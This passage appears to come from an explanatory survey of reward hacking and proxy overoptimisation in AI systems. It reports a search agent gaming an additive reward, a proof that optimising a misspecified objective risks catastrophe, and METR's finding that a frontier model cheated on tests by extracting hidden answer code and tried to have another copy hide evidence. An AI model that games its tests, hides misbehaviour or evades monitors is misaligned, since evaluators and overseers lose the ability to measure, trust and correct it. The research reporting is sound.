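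Because of the logarithm, each further improvement takes much more data. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, and the best of the 100 is on average about 2.5σ better than a typical answer. For 1,000 answers, it takes 499,500 comparisons, and the best is about 3.2σ better. About a hundred times as much data adds only about 0.7σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion, and it fitted closely. As in the 2022 study, the judge was a model, so the results don't show how quickly people's own ratings would fall.

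#### From a worse answer to a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that finds the best policy for a slightly wrong objective. They prove that the result tends to be catastrophic if the objective rewards only outcomes, stays fixed, and contains too little information about what the designers value. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. It would do little damage if it acted at random, because it could hardly write a change that anyone would accept, but a very capable agent could find extreme ways of scoring well that nobody had thought to rule out. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives better results than either extreme, as in the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

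The proof depends on the strong assumptions that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless and that the agent reaches the true maximum of its objective. Large training runs usually stop well before any optimum, and developers often change an objective when they see it fail, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is a reason not to assume that a more thorough search is always safer, but it gives no estimate of how capable a system would have to be for the danger to be real.

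### Reward hacking in recent systems

*What Broke & Why* describes a training run for an agent that was meant to search for information and answer questions correctly. The reward also gave separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. Around step 500, about 26.8% of answers on held-out questions exactly matched the correct one. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The developers later doubled the maximum answer length, which did not help. The guide attributes the problem to adding the parts of the reward together, which let the agent earn points for looking thorough without being right.

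More exploration would not have fixed that reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using simple grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Frontier models often scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden goal, even without training on the games, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper attributes the problem to optimising a proxy with a capable model, and suggests that the standard remedies for poor exploration are unlikely to solve it.

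One remedy for reward hacking is to restrict the search. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of the weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They then limited the changes to a set of directions taken from a clean run. On mathematics problems, this delayed the hacking and preserved more of the model's real ability. Restricting the search can therefore help when the objective is flawed, although it might also rule out good solutions that the clean run never approached.

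Some frontier models also exploit the tests used to measure them. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, in its own documentation, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating.

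The cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
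| As success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's results can't show whether training rewarded the model for cheating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against automatically blaming the objective for a failure, which could also come from what the system learned or from how it carried out the task. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to examine how its training tasks scored similar tricks. If the tricks earned reward, the model would be the result of a search that succeeded at the wrong objective. If they didn't, the cheating might have carried over from other tasks or come from pretraining text.

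METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would worry more if later models appeared to cheat much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. The cases OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehaviour.

Developers who keep changing a model until their monitors find nothing are running a search that favors models the monitors don't flag. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection, in which researchers choose between training methods, to be much weaker than gradient descent. Training the model against its monitor is a more direct danger. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, because this gives the model less incentive to hide its intentions there.
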